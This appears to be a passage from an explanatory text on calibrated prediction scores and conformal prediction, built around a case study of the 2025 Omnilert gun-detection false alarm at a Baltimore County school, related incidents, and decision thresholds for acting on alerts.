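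Another problem is that labels chosen by vote can make the prediction set too small. Suppose 70% of people call a kind of picture a cat and 30% call it a dog, while the network always gives cat 0.95 and dog 0.05. The voted label is always "cat", so every score is 0.05 and the set contains only "cat". The set always includes the voted label, but it includes a randomly chosen person's answer only 70% of the time, well below the promised 90%. *Conformal Prediction under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) reports such undercoverage. If a different random person labelled each of the 99 pictures, about 30 labels would be "dog", with a score of 0.95. The 90th smallest score would then be 0.95, and the set would contain both animals.

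### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The company Omnilert makes the system, which searches images from school cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

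- **7:04 pm:** The system issued an alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 pm:** Two school safety officials and a representative of the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 pm:** The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- **7:23 pm:** The first police officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

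Police drew their guns, and Allen later said they handcuffed him. Under the district's rules, its central safety office decides whether to involve the police, and principals receive alerts only for their information.

#### What the state inspector found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints. Its investigators concluded that the system had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, and had not simply mistaken a chip bag for a gun, The Baltimore Banner reported. He was holding an item near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. A company spokesperson had instead pointed to the lighting on the bag and other issues with the image. Both accounts are consistent with a network that responds to features common in pictures of guns, even when those features aren't enough to establish that a gun is present.

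The inspector also explained how the principal missed the cancellation. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after speaking with the police, who had already cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before turning the system on, but it supplied no attendance records to confirm this.

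The office recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* cites another concern from the report, that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

Investigators found no racial bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and not a person's race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, disputes the finding. A detector can have different error rates for different groups even if race isn't an input, so comparing false alerts between groups would be a stronger test.

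#### What the lawsuit alleges

On 17 November 2026, Allen and three other current and former students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, alleges in its press release *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) that the system reported a 90% probability of a gun. In its case summary, *Omnilert*, the committee also alleges that the company's human reviewers missed the error and forwarded the alert. According to the complaint, the principal later sent the resource officer a screenshot of the alert without checking whether it was still active.

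The students allege that the police searched them unlawfully. 99.3 The Fox's *High School Students Sue Over AI System That Flagged Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, three of the four did not appear in the image. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's accusation that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The students want damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

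Omnilert and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit. Omnilert has previously said that the system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and sending it for human review. The district has accepted the inspector's recommendations and reported that it retrained all administrators in November 2025. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that the district continues to defend the system.

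#### How reliable the alerts are

The complaint also alleges that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) compares this claim with the inspector's more specific figures. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software initially flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that then reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. If both figures apply to the same period, fewer than 4 in every 10,000 flagged objects led to a police notification.

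Some of the alerts that didn't require the police involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes by the software. The figures also cover alerts at every confidence level, so they don't prove that a score of 90% was miscalibrated. Testing that would require counting how many alerts with scores near 90% showed a real gun. But the base-rate calculation does predict a low rate of real threats among alerts when guns are rare.

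#### Two separate failures

The network made an error at 7:04, and people corrected it within two minutes. The police came because the principal did not notice that the alert had been cancelled. A better-calibrated network might have given the image a lower score and prevented the alert. Better phone notifications would have kept the police away this time, but they would not have reduced the number of false alerts. If the allegation about Omnilert's reviewers is true, the first human check also failed.

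### Other false alarms and a missed gun

A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon.

Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team. The district's head of security said that it has had no false positives, according to an article on the website of FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch. He may be counting only alerts that led to a response, so his statement doesn't show that the software makes fewer errors there. But limiting who receives an alert does remove the route by which the Kenwood alert reached the police.

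Detectors that don't use cameras also raise false alarms. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off a system that looks for hidden weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), the system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent said the result was not close. CurvePoint, the developer, replied that the school was a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". If CurvePoint is right about the cause, distribution shift was at least part of the problem.

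Missing a real gun can be far worse than a false alarm. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed a 16-year-old girl. The school had Omnilert's system, but SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* reports that it issued no alert before the shooting began. The company has claimed that the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading. Raising the alert threshold would prevent some false alarms like the one at Kenwood, but the system would also miss more real guns.

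### Questions to ask before acting on a score

A user should first ask what data the developer used to calibrate the score. A useful answer would name the cameras, lighting, distances and objects people were carrying, and would include results from the place where the system is now in use. If no labelled data from that place exist, collecting a few hundred examples is usually enough to reveal a large calibration error. For a rare category such as guns, most of those examples should be images the system has flagged, because a random sample would probably contain no guns.

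How common the category is in use also matters. A seller may quote results from a test in which half the images showed a gun, and the buyer has to correct for the difference between that share and the share in actual use. The most direct evidence is a record of past alerts, with the score and outcome of each.

It also matters whether the system can decline to answer. A "none of these" response helps only if someone is available to examine the input. That person needs to see the original image and the current status of the alert, and must be free to disagree with the score.

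Finally, the user should ask what each kind of error costs. As in the umbrella example, acting is worthwhile when the probability is above

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This threshold can be different for each action. Suppose that missing a gun is 1,000 times as bad as having someone glance at an image unnecessarily. The threshold for looking is then about 0.1%, so someone should look at an image with a 0.9% chance of showing a gun. If missing a gun is only 20 times as bad as sending armed police to confront a child with a bag of chips, the threshold for sending them is about 4.8%, and the same image falls below it.
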